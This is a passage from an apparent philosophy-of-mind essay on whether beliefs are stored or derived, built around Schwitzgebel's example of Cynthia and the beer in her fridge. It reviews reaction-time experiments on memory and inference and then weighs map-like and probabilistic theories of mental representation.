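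The copies may instead differ in detail. The shopping fragment might contain "we have four Lucky Lagers left", and the one for relaxing at home only "there's beer in the fridge". If just one fragment is active when Cynthia wants a beer, we can ignore everything in the other two. But if each fragment has four contents of its own and Cynthia can draw on all three, there are 4,095 possible answers about content as well. Her situation on the couch doesn't settle which fragments she is using, because while relaxing at home she might also be wondering whether her roommate has finished the beer.

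### What Cynthia stores

Schwitzgebel lists the possibilities for just two contents, "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge". Cynthia might have stored either one and left the other tacit. She might have stored both, or she might have stored neither if she can derive them from something else. A representationalist who appeals to core beliefs has to say that exactly one of these possibilities is true of her.

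"There's beer in the fridge" could be tacit, since she can derive it from "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" once she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer. She could also derive the specific content from the vaguer one, if she has stored "the only beer we ever buy is Lucky Lager". If minds store as little as they can, we might expect the core to contain mostly specific contents, from which a person can derive the vaguer ones. But we don't know that minds store so little. Someone who sees beer in her fridge every day might well store "there's beer in the fridge" too, so that she doesn't have to derive it.

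The appeal to core beliefs replaces a billion stored candidates with a handful, but does not settle which handful. It also does not reduce the number of contents Cynthia could have acted on. Pautz quotes Fodor's motto, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, a person cannot act on a tacit belief until she derives it and so forms a representation of it. Cynthia could derive any of the billion contents while she is still on the couch, and then act on it.

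She may have to derive a belief before she can get up. Suppose she wants a beer, and the only relevant belief she has stored is that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. Her desire is about beer and her belief is about Lucky Lager, so for them to interact because of their contents, something in her mind has to connect the two. She might derive "there's beer in the door" and act on that. If she wanted a Lucky Lager specifically, she could skip this step, and her trip to the fridge would look the same.

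## Can experiments tell a stored belief from a derived one?

If Cynthia has stored "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" and has to derive "there's beer in the fridge" from it, the derivation should take time, which a psychologist might be able to measure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict such a delay, arguing that, all else being equal, it takes longer to infer something than to activate a representation one already has.

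They don't think a single response time can show whether a belief is stored or derived. A person may struggle to remember the password for a website she hasn't visited in years, yet quickly see that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, which she has presumably never considered. They predict only that, other things being equal, a person responds faster when the belief is stored.

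In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel considers testing whether a belief is stored or derived by comparing how fast people answer questions about beer and about Lucky Lager. He thinks we probably couldn't separate the effect of storage from the time it takes to process the words, or from anything else that makes a question easier or harder. He also thinks cognitive science offers no evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs. But psychologists have been timing people's answers since the 1960s to find out what they retrieve and what they infer.

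### Sorting cards

In an experiment Jerome Bruner and his colleagues reported in 1956, some people picked out the spades and clubs from a deck of cards, and others the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both groups were making the same pile, but the first group was much faster and made fewer mistakes.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of the representations. When someone in the first group sees a spade, she categorizes it as a spade, finds a match in her instructions, and puts it on the pile. Someone in the second group probably also sees it as a spade, but then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. Other features of form matter too. People apply concepts that join two conditions with "and" faster and with fewer errors than concepts that join them with "or".

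A dispositionalist might say that believing one's task is to collect non-diamonds and non-hearts is partly a disposition to sort slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from. Schwitzgebel can accept that representations produce it, because he only declines to define belief in terms of them. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a representation affects what people do with it, but weaker evidence about what a belief is.

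The result is also hard to extend to beliefs people have held for a long time. The card sorters had just heard their instructions and could repeat the wording to themselves as they worked. Cynthia learned about her beer mostly by seeing it, so there may have been no wording to keep. Even a card sorter might drop the negative wording after an hour of practice and look for black cards. Bruner's group also knew which instruction each person had received, and then measured how fast they sorted. We would instead have to infer Cynthia's representation from her speed, and many things besides a negation can slow a person down.

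### Canaries and skin

In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian used response times to infer how people store facts. Quillian had built a computer model of memory that saved space by storing each fact only once, at the most general level where it holds. "Has skin" goes with *animal*, "can fly" with *bird*, and "can sing" with *canary*. To find out that a canary has skin, the program has to go from *canary* to *bird* to *animal*. If human memory works the same way, people should need more time for each extra step.

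Collins and Quillian showed people simple sentences and had them press one button for true and another for false. People were fastest to confirm that a canary can sing, slower to confirm that it can fly, and slowest to confirm that it has skin. Each level of generality added roughly 75 milliseconds. Collins and Quillian concluded that people store the general fact and infer that it applies to canaries. In the debate about belief, "canaries have skin" would be a tacit belief for most of us, and these response times are the kind of evidence that Schwitzgebel says does not exist.

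But the people in the experiment may have been responding to how closely the words were associated. In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people verify sentences faster when the subject and predicate are closely related. They are quicker to agree that a dog is an animal than that a dog is a mammal, although *mammal* comes between *dog* and *animal* in Quillian's hierarchy. People can also think of an example of a bird as quickly as an example of an animal, which suggests that they can reach a category without following a path through the hierarchy.

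People usually confirm a true sentence faster if they often produce its predicate when given the subject and asked what comes to mind. Some psychologists think this reflects the order in which people retrieve facts from memory. If so, people may have stored "canaries have skin" and be slow to confirm it only because they retrieve more familiar facts about canaries first. How typical something is of its category also has a separate effect on speed, so people may partly retrieve an association and partly compare the thing with their idea of the category. The 75-millisecond delay is consistent with storage in one place, storage in many places, or no stored sentence about canaries and skin.

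John Anderson (1983) showed that retrieval can be slow even when no inference is needed. He had people learn facts about who was where, such as that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church, and the doctor is in the bank. The more facts they had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognize any one of them. They had studied all of these facts, so a slow answer about the lawyer did not mean that they had derived it. They also took about 100 milliseconds longer to reject a false sentence than to accept a true one, which is more than the time added by each level in Collins and Quillian's experiment.

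This is a problem for the view that Cynthia stores millions of sentences about her beer. With so many facts attached to the same few bottles, we would expect her to be very slow to confirm any of them, but she isn't. Grouping the facts by theme would reduce the delay somewhat. Lynne Reder and Anderson found that people answered more slowly when they had learned about more themes connected with a fictitious person, but the number of facts within the irrelevant themes made no difference. A huge store of beer facts might therefore not slow Cynthia down when someone asks about ketchup, but it could still do so when someone asks about beer, unless she can answer without searching through those facts.

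### When people infer faster than they remember

The prediction that retrieval is faster than inference fails for some materials. In 1972, George Potts gave people paragraphs that ranked four things in order, such as A above B, B above C, and C above D. Some people read only these three neighboring pairs and had to infer that A is above C, B is above D, and A is above D. They judged the inferred pairs more accurately than the ones they had read, and usually faster. von Hecker (2023), in *Mental representation of equivalence and order*, calls this distance effect one of the most robust and often replicated effects in experimental psychology.

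Potts thought that people arranged the four things along an imaginary line, instead of keeping the sentences, and answered by looking at the line. Things far apart on it are easier to tell apart, and the two ends are easiest to find. If this is right, neither "A is above B" nor "A is above D" is stored as a separate sentence. A psychologist who assumed that faster answers came from storage would conclude that people had stored sentences they never read and had derived the sentences they were given.

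Lucky Lager, however, is a kind of beer, not its neighbor in a ranking. Carroll and Kammann (1977) tested both relations in *The dependency of schema formation on type of verbal material*. They gave 60 first-year university students a paragraph about five types of planet. Half read a ranking, in which atmospheric planets are warmer than life-supporting planets, which are warmer than "Blue" planets, and so on. The other half read the same terms linked as categories, for example that all atmospheric planets are life-supporting.

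Each paragraph stated only the four neighboring pairs. The students then judged ten true statements, four they had read and six they had to infer, and ten false statements that reversed them. The percentages of correct answers after the first reading were as follows.

| Statement | Neighboring pairs | More distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, true | 87 | 88 |
| Ranking, false | 77 | 90 |
| Categories, true | 87 | 72 |
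| Categories, false | 55 | 80 |

For rankings, the students did at least as well on pairs they had never read as on pairs they had read, though the difference was statistically significant only for false statements. For true statements about categories, they did much better on the pairs they had read. Response times showed a similar contrast. Among true pairs that did not involve the first or last planet, the students took an average of 2.99 seconds for neighbors in the ranking and 2.82 seconds for the more distant pair. With categories, they took 2.93 seconds for neighbors and 3.09 seconds for the distant pair.

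So retrieval may be faster than inference for the relation that matters to Cynthia. But the students' answers to false statements about categories suggest that many had misunderstood what they read. They accepted 45 percent of the reversed neighboring pairs, as if "all As are Bs" meant that all Bs are As, even though Carroll and Kammann had warned them against this. They seem to have said "true" to any two terms that had appeared together, and to have been more inclined to say "false" the further apart the terms were. In an earlier study, Richard Griggs gave people instructions with specific examples to prevent this reversal, and their answers about categories then looked like answers about rankings.

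Cynthia is unlikely to make this mistake. She has known for years that Lucky Lager is a beer and that many beers are not Lucky Lager, whereas the students had no independent knowledge of which planets supported life. So we can't tell from the experiment whether she would be slower to derive "beer" from "Lucky Lager" than to retrieve it.

Carroll and Kammann's second experiment, which let 52 high school students look at the paragraph while they answered, helps check Potts's explanation. For the ranking, the students got all the true neighboring pairs right and 85 percent of the more distant ones. The advantage of inferred pairs disappeared, as we would expect if it came from what people had put into memory and not from the questions themselves.

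### Remembering the situation instead of the sentence

People also combine sentences that don't form a ranking. In a 1971 experiment, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks read people short sentences such as "the ants were in the kitchen" and "the jelly was on the table". Each sentence described part of a scene in which ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly that was on the table, but none described all of it. When people were later asked which sentences they had heard, they were most confident of having heard one that described the whole scene. The more of the scene a sentence left out, the less confident they were. In *The abstraction of linguistic ideas* (1972), Bransford and Franks reviewed a series of such studies and concluded that the sentence is a unit of communication and not of memory.

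Suppose Cynthia notices on Monday that there is beer in the door, on Tuesday that it is Lucky Lager, and on Wednesday that there are four bottles. If her memory combines these facts, she may store one detailed content that includes all three and no separate copy of "there's beer in the door". This would support representationalists who think that people store specific contents and derive the vaguer ones. But people's confidence in the full sentence does not prove that they had combined the parts. Someone who had stored every short sentence separately might also feel confident, because the full sentence would match more of them than any short sentence did.

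Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, tried to show that people remember the situation a sentence describes, including details it never states. Some people heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them, which implies that the fish also swam beneath the log. Later, these people tended to think they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles were *beside* the log made this mistake less often, although the altered sentence differed from what they had heard by the same amount. The first group apparently remembered where everything was, which the original and altered sentences described equally well.

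Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Jahn (2004), in *Three turtles in danger*, replicated the result only when the text signaled that the positions mattered causally, for example because the fish might threaten the turtles. In later experiments, Jahn had people judge the sentences in a way that made them consider whether the positions mattered, and they then built the spatial layout spontaneously. In a Bulgarian replication registered in 2025, Rachev did not find the pattern Bransford and colleagues reported, but a database of replications lists that result as uninformative, so it should count little against the original.

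In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two accounts of how people predict what will happen. In one, people learn which features of a situation go with which outcomes. In the other, they build a model of what caused what. Across three experiments, people misremembered events, made wrong predictions and generalized to new situations in ways that fit the causal account better. Shin and colleagues conclude that people compress their experience and prioritize causally relevant information.

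If this holds for kitchens, what Cynthia stores depends on how she uses the information. She needs the beer's position whenever she reaches for it, so she may well store that, but she needs the price only when she is shopping. Someone who will drink anything cold might store only "beer", while her roommate, who collects the bottle caps, might store "Lucky Lager". We could not tell which content either of them had stored from the fridge or from what each had seen in it.

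Even telling Cynthia something would not guarantee that she stored it. Spiro, Esposito and Vondruska (1978), in *The Representation of Derivable Information in Memory*, asked what happens when a text states something that readers could have worked out for themselves. A reader who can easily derive a fact has little need to store it separately. If Cynthia is looking at four bottles of Lucky Lager when her roommate says "there's beer in the fridge", she may not store the remark separately.

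### Plausibility, gist and detail

Cynthia might also answer a question about the beer without retrieving a belief about it or deriving one from anything specific. Reder had people read short stories and then judge statements about them. Some had to say whether a statement had appeared in the story, and others only whether it was plausible given the story. As the delay grew to two days, people's speed came to depend less on whether the statement had appeared and more on how plausible it was. Even those asked whether a statement had appeared often seemed to judge its plausibility instead.

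In 1982, Reder argued that people can answer a question either by searching memory for an exact match or by judging whether the claim is plausible, and that they often try the second strategy first. If Cynthia quickly agrees that there are fewer than a hundred bottles in her fridge, she may only be judging that this is plausible. Her answer would not mean that she had stored the claim or derived it from a stored count.

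According to Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store two kinds of memory of the same experience at the same time. Verbatim memories preserve its exact details, and gist memories preserve its meaning, often at several levels of precision. Someone who sees four bottles of beer in the fridge might store the number four, the rough idea that there are a few, and the still vaguer idea that there is some beer rather than none. She does not have to extract the vague ideas from the precise one later. Brainerd and Reyna thus reject an assumption common in the debate about core and tacit beliefs, that a mind with a detailed content has little reason to store a vague one as well.

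In 1984, Brainerd and Johannes Kingma reported that children's success at inferring that A is longer than C did not depend on whether they could remember the premises, that A is longer than B and B is longer than C. If the children had derived the answer from stored premises, they should have done worse after forgetting them. Brainerd and Kingma proposed that the children relied on the gist, for example that things get shorter toward one end. This fits Potts's results, since an overall order gives the answers to both kinds of question.

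Brainerd and Reyna also hold that verbatim memories fade faster than gist, and that adults prefer to reason with the least precise gist that will do for the task. Their view predicts that Cynthia has stored "there's beer in the fridge" as well as the brand and the number, and that she will probably use the vague content if all she wants is a beer. After a week away, she may have only the vague content left. But the preference is only a tendency, and what people rely on also depends on the task and on the material they have learned. If Cynthia is worried that her roommate drank three of the four bottles, she has a reason to use the number.

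Salthouse, in *Number of Memory Representations in Perceptual Concepts*, came closer than most to counting representations directly. He adapted a task in which people memorize a short list of items and then say whether a test item was on it. In the standard version with digits, each extra item on the list adds about 38 milliseconds, so response times can indicate how many items a person is checking. Salthouse instead used dot patterns that belonged to the same concept, and compared response times for lists of different lengths. He concluded that people used several specific representations at first, but a single generic one after a moderate amount of experience.

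Someone who has opened the same fridge a thousand times may likewise have replaced many specific memories with one general one. Bransford and Franks's listeners seemed to do the opposite when they combined fragments into a detailed whole. The two results don't conflict, because seeing many similar things is different from hearing many parts of one scene. So we can't assume in advance that a mind stores contents at its most specific level or at its vaguest.

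### What would count as a fair test?

Invented numbers can illustrate Schwitzgebel's worry about language. Suppose Cynthia has stored only "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge". A question about beer takes her 900 milliseconds to read and answer, plus 80 to derive the answer, for a total of 980. The question about Lucky Lager takes her 100 milliseconds longer to read, but she can retrieve the answer directly, so she takes 1,000. Because she answered the beer question faster, we would wrongly conclude that she had stored the content about beer.

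We can rule out the effect of a question's wording by asking everyone the same question and varying what they have learned. Psychologists could teach people that "Brenner" is a brand of beer, then tell half of them that there is beer in a certain cupboard and the other half that there is Brenner in it. Later, they would ask everyone, "Is there beer in the cupboard?" If people answer faster when they have stored the content than when they must derive it, the first group should have shorter response times, say 900 milliseconds rather than 980.

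The groups would have to be alike in other ways too. People recognize the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", so merely having heard "beer" might speed up the first group. The experimenters could mention beer equally often to both groups, but they would also have to teach both the same number of facts about it, since Anderson's results show that extra facts slow retrieval. They would have to wait until people had stopped repeating the sentence to themselves. They could put the beer somewhere unlikely, such as inside a piano, to stop people from judging plausibility instead of remembering. Only each person's first answer would be informative, because people may store the belief that there is beer in the piano once they have derived it.

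If the second group were reliably slower, this would be good evidence that many of them had stored the specific content and derived the vaguer one when asked. Equal speeds would be harder to interpret. People might have derived "there's beer in the piano" as soon as they heard about the Brenner and stored both, or they might have derived it during the test, too fast for us to notice. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment as evidence that inference can be automatic and unconscious. People read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to be aware of it. They responded faster to an 8 afterward, but seeing an 8 equally briefly did not make them faster to respond to a 3. The faster and more automatic an inference is, the harder it is to detect from response times.

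It might help to avoid asking people whether a sentence is true. Tobias Richter and his colleagues have people read true and false sentences while they do an unrelated task. If a person is inclined to say "yes" to a true sentence, she should be slower when the task requires her to say "no". Several studies have found this kind of interference. But a person still has to read "there's beer in the piano", and that may be enough to make her derive it.

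A fair test must also allow that people may have stored neither sentence. Potts's distance effect is valuable here because he had a specific idea of what people stored instead, and it predicted a pattern of response times that a list of stored sentences would not easily produce. A representationalist who made an equally specific proposal about brands and kinds of beer could test it in a similar way. Schwitzgebel is too pessimistic if he means that nobody could test whether people store one content and derive another. For facts that people learn in a laboratory, a careful experimenter could find evidence either way.

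His argument is stronger in Cynthia's case. Nobody controlled what she learned about her fridge, and we can't compare her with an otherwise identical person who learned only that it contained beer. The most we could do is apply a general finding to her. If people who learn about a brand usually store the brand and derive the rest, she probably does too. We would then have reason to think she has a stored belief about Lucky Lager, but we still wouldn't know whether she retrieved it, or first derived something vaguer from it, while she sat on the couch with nobody asking her questions.

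## Could one map-like representation replace many separate beliefs?

When we ask whether Cynthia retrieved a belief about beer or one about Lucky Lager, we treat these as separate items in her mind. Some philosophers think her mind contains something less like a list of sentences than like a map. A map of a town may show that the church is north of the river, a short walk from the school, and closer to the bridge than to the station. The map has no separate part for each fact. The church's symbol helps to show all of them, so it makes no sense to ask which part of the map shows only that the church is north of the river. If Cynthia's knowledge of her fridge is like this, it may make no more sense to ask which of a billion beliefs she retrieved.

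In a paper published posthumously in 1931, Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. In *Mental Maps*, Blumson traces the comparison through Armstrong's 1973 book to David Lewis in 1994 and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson in 1996.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis imagines tearing up a sheet of paper that carries the information that one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the sheet is covered with writing, we may be able to tear out a sentence with that content and no other. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will show other things too, such as that the suburbs are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make a similar point about jigsaw puzzles. We could cut a map into many different puzzles, but no puzzle's pieces would be more basic than another's, because a map has no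 natural smallest piece that can be true or false.

Lewis concludes that if our minds work like this, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". We have beliefs the way we have the mumps, which is a single condition despite its plural name. He doesn't claim to know that minds work like this, and he thinks our everyday understanding of belief leaves the matter open.

### A plan of Cynthia's kitchen

Suppose Cynthia has something like a floor plan of her kitchen in her head, with four marks on it. Measured in feet from the southwest corner, their positions are:

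- doorway: 0 east, 0 north
- table: 12 east, 0 north
- sink: 0 east, 9 north
- fridge: 12 east, 9 north

These eight numbers determine the whole plan. The plan shows that the fridge is directly north of the table, directly east of the sink, 15 feet from the doorway, and nearer to the table than to the sink. We can also read off vaguer contents, such as that the fridge is less than 20 feet from the doorway, less than 21 feet, and so on without end.

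Now suppose her roommate pushes the fridge four feet south along the wall. Cynthia has to move only one mark.

| Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from doorway to fridge | 15 feet | 13 feet |
| Distance from table to fridge | 9 feet | 5 feet |
| Distance from sink to fridge | 12 feet | about 12.6 feet |
| Is the fridge directly east of the sink? | yes | no |
| Is the fridge directly north of the table? | yes | yes |
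| Distance from doorway to sink | 9 feet | 9 feet |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favor of maps, because when a person changes one belief, many others seem to change with it effortlessly. If Cynthia had stored the distances between thirty kitchen items as sentences, she would have 435 sentences, and moving the fridge would leave her with 29 to find and correct. With a plan, she avoids those corrections, but she still has to read off a new distance when she needs it, because nothing on the plan has the content "13 feet" by itself.

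Potts's experiments give some support to the idea that people store information this way. Participants judged distant pairs in a ranking faster than neighboring ones, and seemed to be consulting an imaginary line, which is a one-dimensional map. But Carroll and Kammann's students did not do the same with categories, and Lucky Lager is related to beer by category.

The map theory handles differences in specificity well for beliefs about where the beer is. A single mark in the fridge door shows that the beer is in the door, in the fridge and in the kitchen, so we don't have to decide which of these contents Cynthia stored and which she would have to derive.

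### How do maps differ from sentences?

Camp begins *Why Maps are Not Propositional* by noting that maps, like sentences, have parts that can be recombined. We can make indefinitely many seating charts from the same set of names by putting them in different places, just as we can make many sentences from the same words. So we can't conclude that thought is like language merely because people can recombine the parts of their thoughts.

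The parts of a sentence, however, have different jobs. In "the fridge is north of the table", the words "is north of" leave two gaps for the names of things. We can also put the whole sentence inside a longer one, such as "if the fridge is north of the table, the roommate has moved it", and put that inside a longer one still. On Cynthia's plan, no mark stands for "north of". The fridge's mark is simply above the table's. In a 2007 paper, Camp explained that a map works by matching the layout of its marks to the layout of the things they stand for. All the marks share one space, and none is nested inside another as a clause is nested in a sentence. Camp allows that an extremely long sentence could carry the same information as a map, so the difference she has in mind is in how the two work. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, she discusses only physical maps and leaves for later whether her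 conclusions extend to the structure of the mind.

Blumson denies that maps and sentences have different kinds of structure, and he uses contour lines as an example. If we know the height of one line, and that each line is a fixed interval above or below its neighbor, we can work out the height of any number of lines by repeating one rule. We understand "the father of the father of Annette" in much the same way. If Blumson is right, the map theory is not a real alternative to Fodor's language of thought. But this wouldn't give Cynthia a separate representation for each belief, because Blumson's rules start from medium-sized parts of a map and don't require it to have smallest parts.

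A related dispute about blank space on maps affects what we should say Cynthia believes. Suppose her plan shows beer in the fridge door and nothing on the main shelf. Does she believe that there is no beer on the main shelf? Michael Rescorla would presumably say that the plan represents the absence of beer there. On a map where gray stands for mountains, he argues, a gap between two gray areas represents a gap in the range. Blumson thinks we merely infer the gap, because a cooperative mapmaker would have colored it gray if there were mountains there. His explanation is plausible for printed maps, but nobody drew the map in Cynthia's head to inform her. A mental map would need some other way to distinguish a shelf she has checked from one she has never looked at.

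### What a map leaves out and what it adds

Schwitzgebel asks what a single map-like representation would have to include to cover everything Cynthia believes about the beer. She is unsure exactly where it is and how many bottles are left, so the map would have to be fuzzy or carry probabilities. It would also need labels. "Lucky Lager" is the obvious one, but she might not remember the name. She may think of it as the beer with puzzles in its caps, or think that it is either Lucky Lager or Pabst. The more labels like these we add, the more of the map's content is the kind that sentences express well.

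Other contents are even harder to represent on a map. Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, ask what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee, or to a belief about what Sam thinks Cathy said. Even simple vague contents can be hard to map. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open their number and shape, but it is hard to draw lakes without settling both.

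Margolis and Laurence also argue that some thoughts must have a single content. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" carries no information about how far apart the cities are. If we understand it by having a thought with the same content, that thought isn't like a map. Lewis's defenders could deny that understanding works this way, or accept that minds use maps for some purposes and sentences for others. The second reply seems more realistic, but we can still ask which sentences Cynthia retrieved.

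A map can also imply more than a person believes. On Cynthia's original plan, the doorway, the table and the fridge form a triangle, so the plan implies that the angles between them add up to 180 degrees. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who knew no geometry could have a map with a triangle on it without believing this. As with the divisibility of 112 by 3, the map theorist needs to explain which implications of a representation a person believes. The theorist might count only what Cynthia's mind ordinarily reads off the plan when she finds her way around. That would exclude the claim about the angles, but Cynthia's beliefs would then depend on how she uses the plan as well as on what it shows.

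Schwitzgebel adds that if such a complex representation contained a hidden contradiction, everything would follow from it. This is less of a danger for the layout than for the labels, because a flat plan with one mark for each item always shows an arrangement that could exist. But people do hold inconsistent beliefs about layouts, and no single map could show Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad. He would have needed at least two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would then have to explain how a person's maps are related and why they repeat so much of each other's content.

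### Which part of the map did she use?

Working memory holds very little at once, so it is hard to see how a map of everything Cynthia knows about her fridge could fit. Schwitzgebel thinks she could at most attend to some aspects of the map. That brings back the Problem of Causal Specification, because we would have to say which aspects.

A map theorist can reply that the map may guide Cynthia without all of it entering working memory, just as a sailor can steer by a chart without memorizing it. She can also use part of the map without retrieving a sentence. If her mind uses the area around the fridge, that area shows both that the beer is in the door and that it is in the fridge, so there is no need to choose between the two. The area may not have an exact edge, either. The fridge might strongly influence what she does, the table less so, and the sink hardly at all.

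This reply works for location but not for brand. Cynthia's mind could use both the mark in the fridge door and the label "Lucky Lager", or only the mark. We could erase the label and leave the mark, so there seems to be a fact about whether the label had any effect on her. The same is true of labels about price. Schwitzgebel is right that his problem returns, but it now concerns a few labels instead of a billion sentences.

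We could find out which parts of what Cynthia has stored are separate by looking at what she can forget. Gareth Evans suggested a similar test for language, in which we work out which rules people use to understand sentences by seeing which abilities they gain and lose independently. Blumson applies the same idea to people who read maps. If Cynthia can forget the brand and remember the shelf, she has stored them as separate parts. If she never forgets that there is beer in the fridge while remembering that there is beer in its door, we have no reason to treat those as two parts. But this would not show that she has a map, because someone who had stored only a sentence about the door could derive the one about the fridge and would show the same pattern.

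Forgetting may also blur a representation without removing any part of it. Lewis notes that if we break up a hologram of a map, each fragment loses detail, but the most prominent features are the last to disappear. After a week away, Cynthia might remember only roughly that there is some beer in the fridge. Brainerd and Reyna would say that she had stored this gist alongside the exact details from the start. On the hologram model, the gist is what remains of a single representation that used to be more precise.

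### Separate, overlapping or all-embracing

Cynthia has many beliefs near the ones about beer. She believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that her roommate loves ketchup, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, that the table came from Ikea, and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. Schwitzgebel thinks a representationalist who puts all the beer beliefs into one complex representation has three ways to deal with the others, all of them bad:

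- She can give each subject its own representation. Cynthia then has billions of closely related representations again, and must have activated some exact set of them.
- She can let the representations overlap. This leads to the same problems and also requires a speculative account of how they overlap.
- She can combine everything into one representation of the whole world. It would be active whenever Cynthia thought about anything, so we could no longer say that she retrieved one representation and combined it with another.

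Overlap is less unusual than Schwitzgebel suggests. Blumson observes that a map of Sydney is part of a map of New South Wales, which is part of a map of Australia. An example Lewis gives for a different purpose shows how overlapping things could still be counted. Suppose a neuron fires every two seconds, and each firing makes a person shiver for four seconds. At any moment two shivers overlap, but we can count them by counting the firings. Cynthia's maps of the fridge, the kitchen and the apartment might be distinct in a similar way, but we would still want to know which of them she used.

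Lewis's view is closest to the third option. He holds that content belongs primarily to the whole system of a person's beliefs and desires, whether or not that system divides into smaller pieces that also have content. On this view, "She went to the fridge because she believes there's beer in it" means she went because of a system according to which, among other things, there is beer in the fridge. Lewis doesn't mind if we call this "one belief", as long as we don't also assume that one belief is the sort of thing that can occupy a causal role. The explanation is then true, and a brain-o-scope could not correct it by finding a more specific belief.

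But Cynthia has much the same system when she forgets about the beer and drinks water. Anderson's finding that extra facts slow retrieval suggests that some of what we know is easier to recall than the rest at a given moment. To explain this, Lewis would have to say that some parts of the system are more available than others. We could then ask which parts were available to Cynthia on the couch.

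### Probabilities instead of marks

Representationalists can avoid some of the trouble with uncertainty by replacing the marks with a model that assigns probabilities. Suppose Cynthia is sure that any beer in the fridge is all one brand and all in one place. Her model might look like this.

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lucky Lager in the door | 0.72 |
| Pabst in the door | 0.08 |
| Lucky Lager on the main shelf | 0.05 |
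| Pabst on the main shelf | 0.10 |
| No beer in the fridge | 0.05 |

We can add up rows to get a probability for contents at every level of detail. The probability is 0.95 for "there's beer in the fridge", 0.80 for "there's beer in the door" and 0.77 for "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge". The model also gives 0.82 for "there's either Lucky Lager in the door or Pabst on the main shelf", which would be awkward to draw.

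A full probability table for Schwitzgebel's nine parameters, with ten values each, would have a billion rows. If the parameters were independent, Cynthia would need only 81 numbers, nine for each parameter, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. If price depended on brand and everything else were independent, she would need 162. A model that stores how the parameters depend on one another can therefore be compact, like a map.

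Such a model could also guide Cynthia without singling out any of the beliefs we would normally cite. Suppose she values a beer of either brand at 1 and the walk at −0.2. Her mind could multiply the probability in each row by the value of what she would find, add the five results and subtract 0.2 for the walk, which gives 0.75 in favor of going. It would never have to represent the content "there's beer in the fridge". Another mind might first add the probabilities of the four rows with beer to get 0.95, and then subtract 0.2. It would reach the same decision but would have represented that content on the way. So whether there is a fact about which content Cynthia used depends on how her mind does the calculation, which we can't tell from the model alone.

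The model also has a drawback, because it doesn't settle what she believes outright. If she believes whatever is at least 75 percent likely, she believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and that there is beer in the door, but not that there is Lucky Lager in the door. Yet she is certain that all the beer is one brand and in one place, and given that, the two things she believes entail the one she doesn't.

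### Is this still representationalism?

A map theorist has to give up the strict form of Presence. Cynthia can believe that there is beer in the fridge without a representation that has exactly that content, as long as this is true according to a map she can use. The theorist also has to revise Kinematics, because Cynthia's beliefs and desires no longer interact one by one. If the whole map always acts together, the theorist has to reject Specificity, but can keep a weaker form of it if Cynthia uses some parts and labels and not others. The theorist can keep Discreteness for the marks and labels themselves, unless they blur as a hologram does.

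Replacing many separate beliefs with one map-like representation is still representationalism in a broad sense, though not the industrial-strength kind. Lewis calls himself a robust realist about whole systems of beliefs and desires, which he takes to be inner states that cause behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him and Armstrong among philosophers who appear to be both functionalists and representationalists. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) think representationalists strengthen their position by allowing that minds store information in diverse formats.

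Tim Crane (2017) moves further away from stored beliefs. He also starts with the whole, which he calls a person's "worldview", but he thinks it may be less specific, coherent and determinate than our belief reports suggest. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, Crane and Katalin Farkas describe the worldview as the totality of a person's dispositions to think, want and feel, and treat a belief report as a simplified model of it. Lewis would say that a report of Cynthia's belief picks out something true according to her map, whereas Crane and Farkas think the report may be more definite than anything in her unconscious mind.

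## Does one level of detail do the causal work?

Crane and Farkas doubt that anything in Cynthia's unconscious mind is as definite as our reports of her beliefs. Yet when someone has two reasons for doing something, we usually assume there is a fact about which one she acted on. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give two examples in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*.

Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. She goes to the office. Either desire, together with its matching belief, might have caused her to go, or both might have. Ramsey and colleagues think we treat which of these happened as an empirical question. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, and her desire to send e-mail had no effect this time. That could be true even if she would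 have gone anyway, because the desire to send e-mail might have caused her to go if she hadn't wanted to see him.

In the other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may also have drawn the conclusion earlier and be repeating it now.

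Ramsey and colleagues use these examples to argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another, and that some neural networks contain no such states. If they are right about everyday psychology, Schwitzgebel's Specificity thesis would be common sense, and representationalists did not invent the idea that one belief rather than another causes an action.

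### Separate reasons and nested contents

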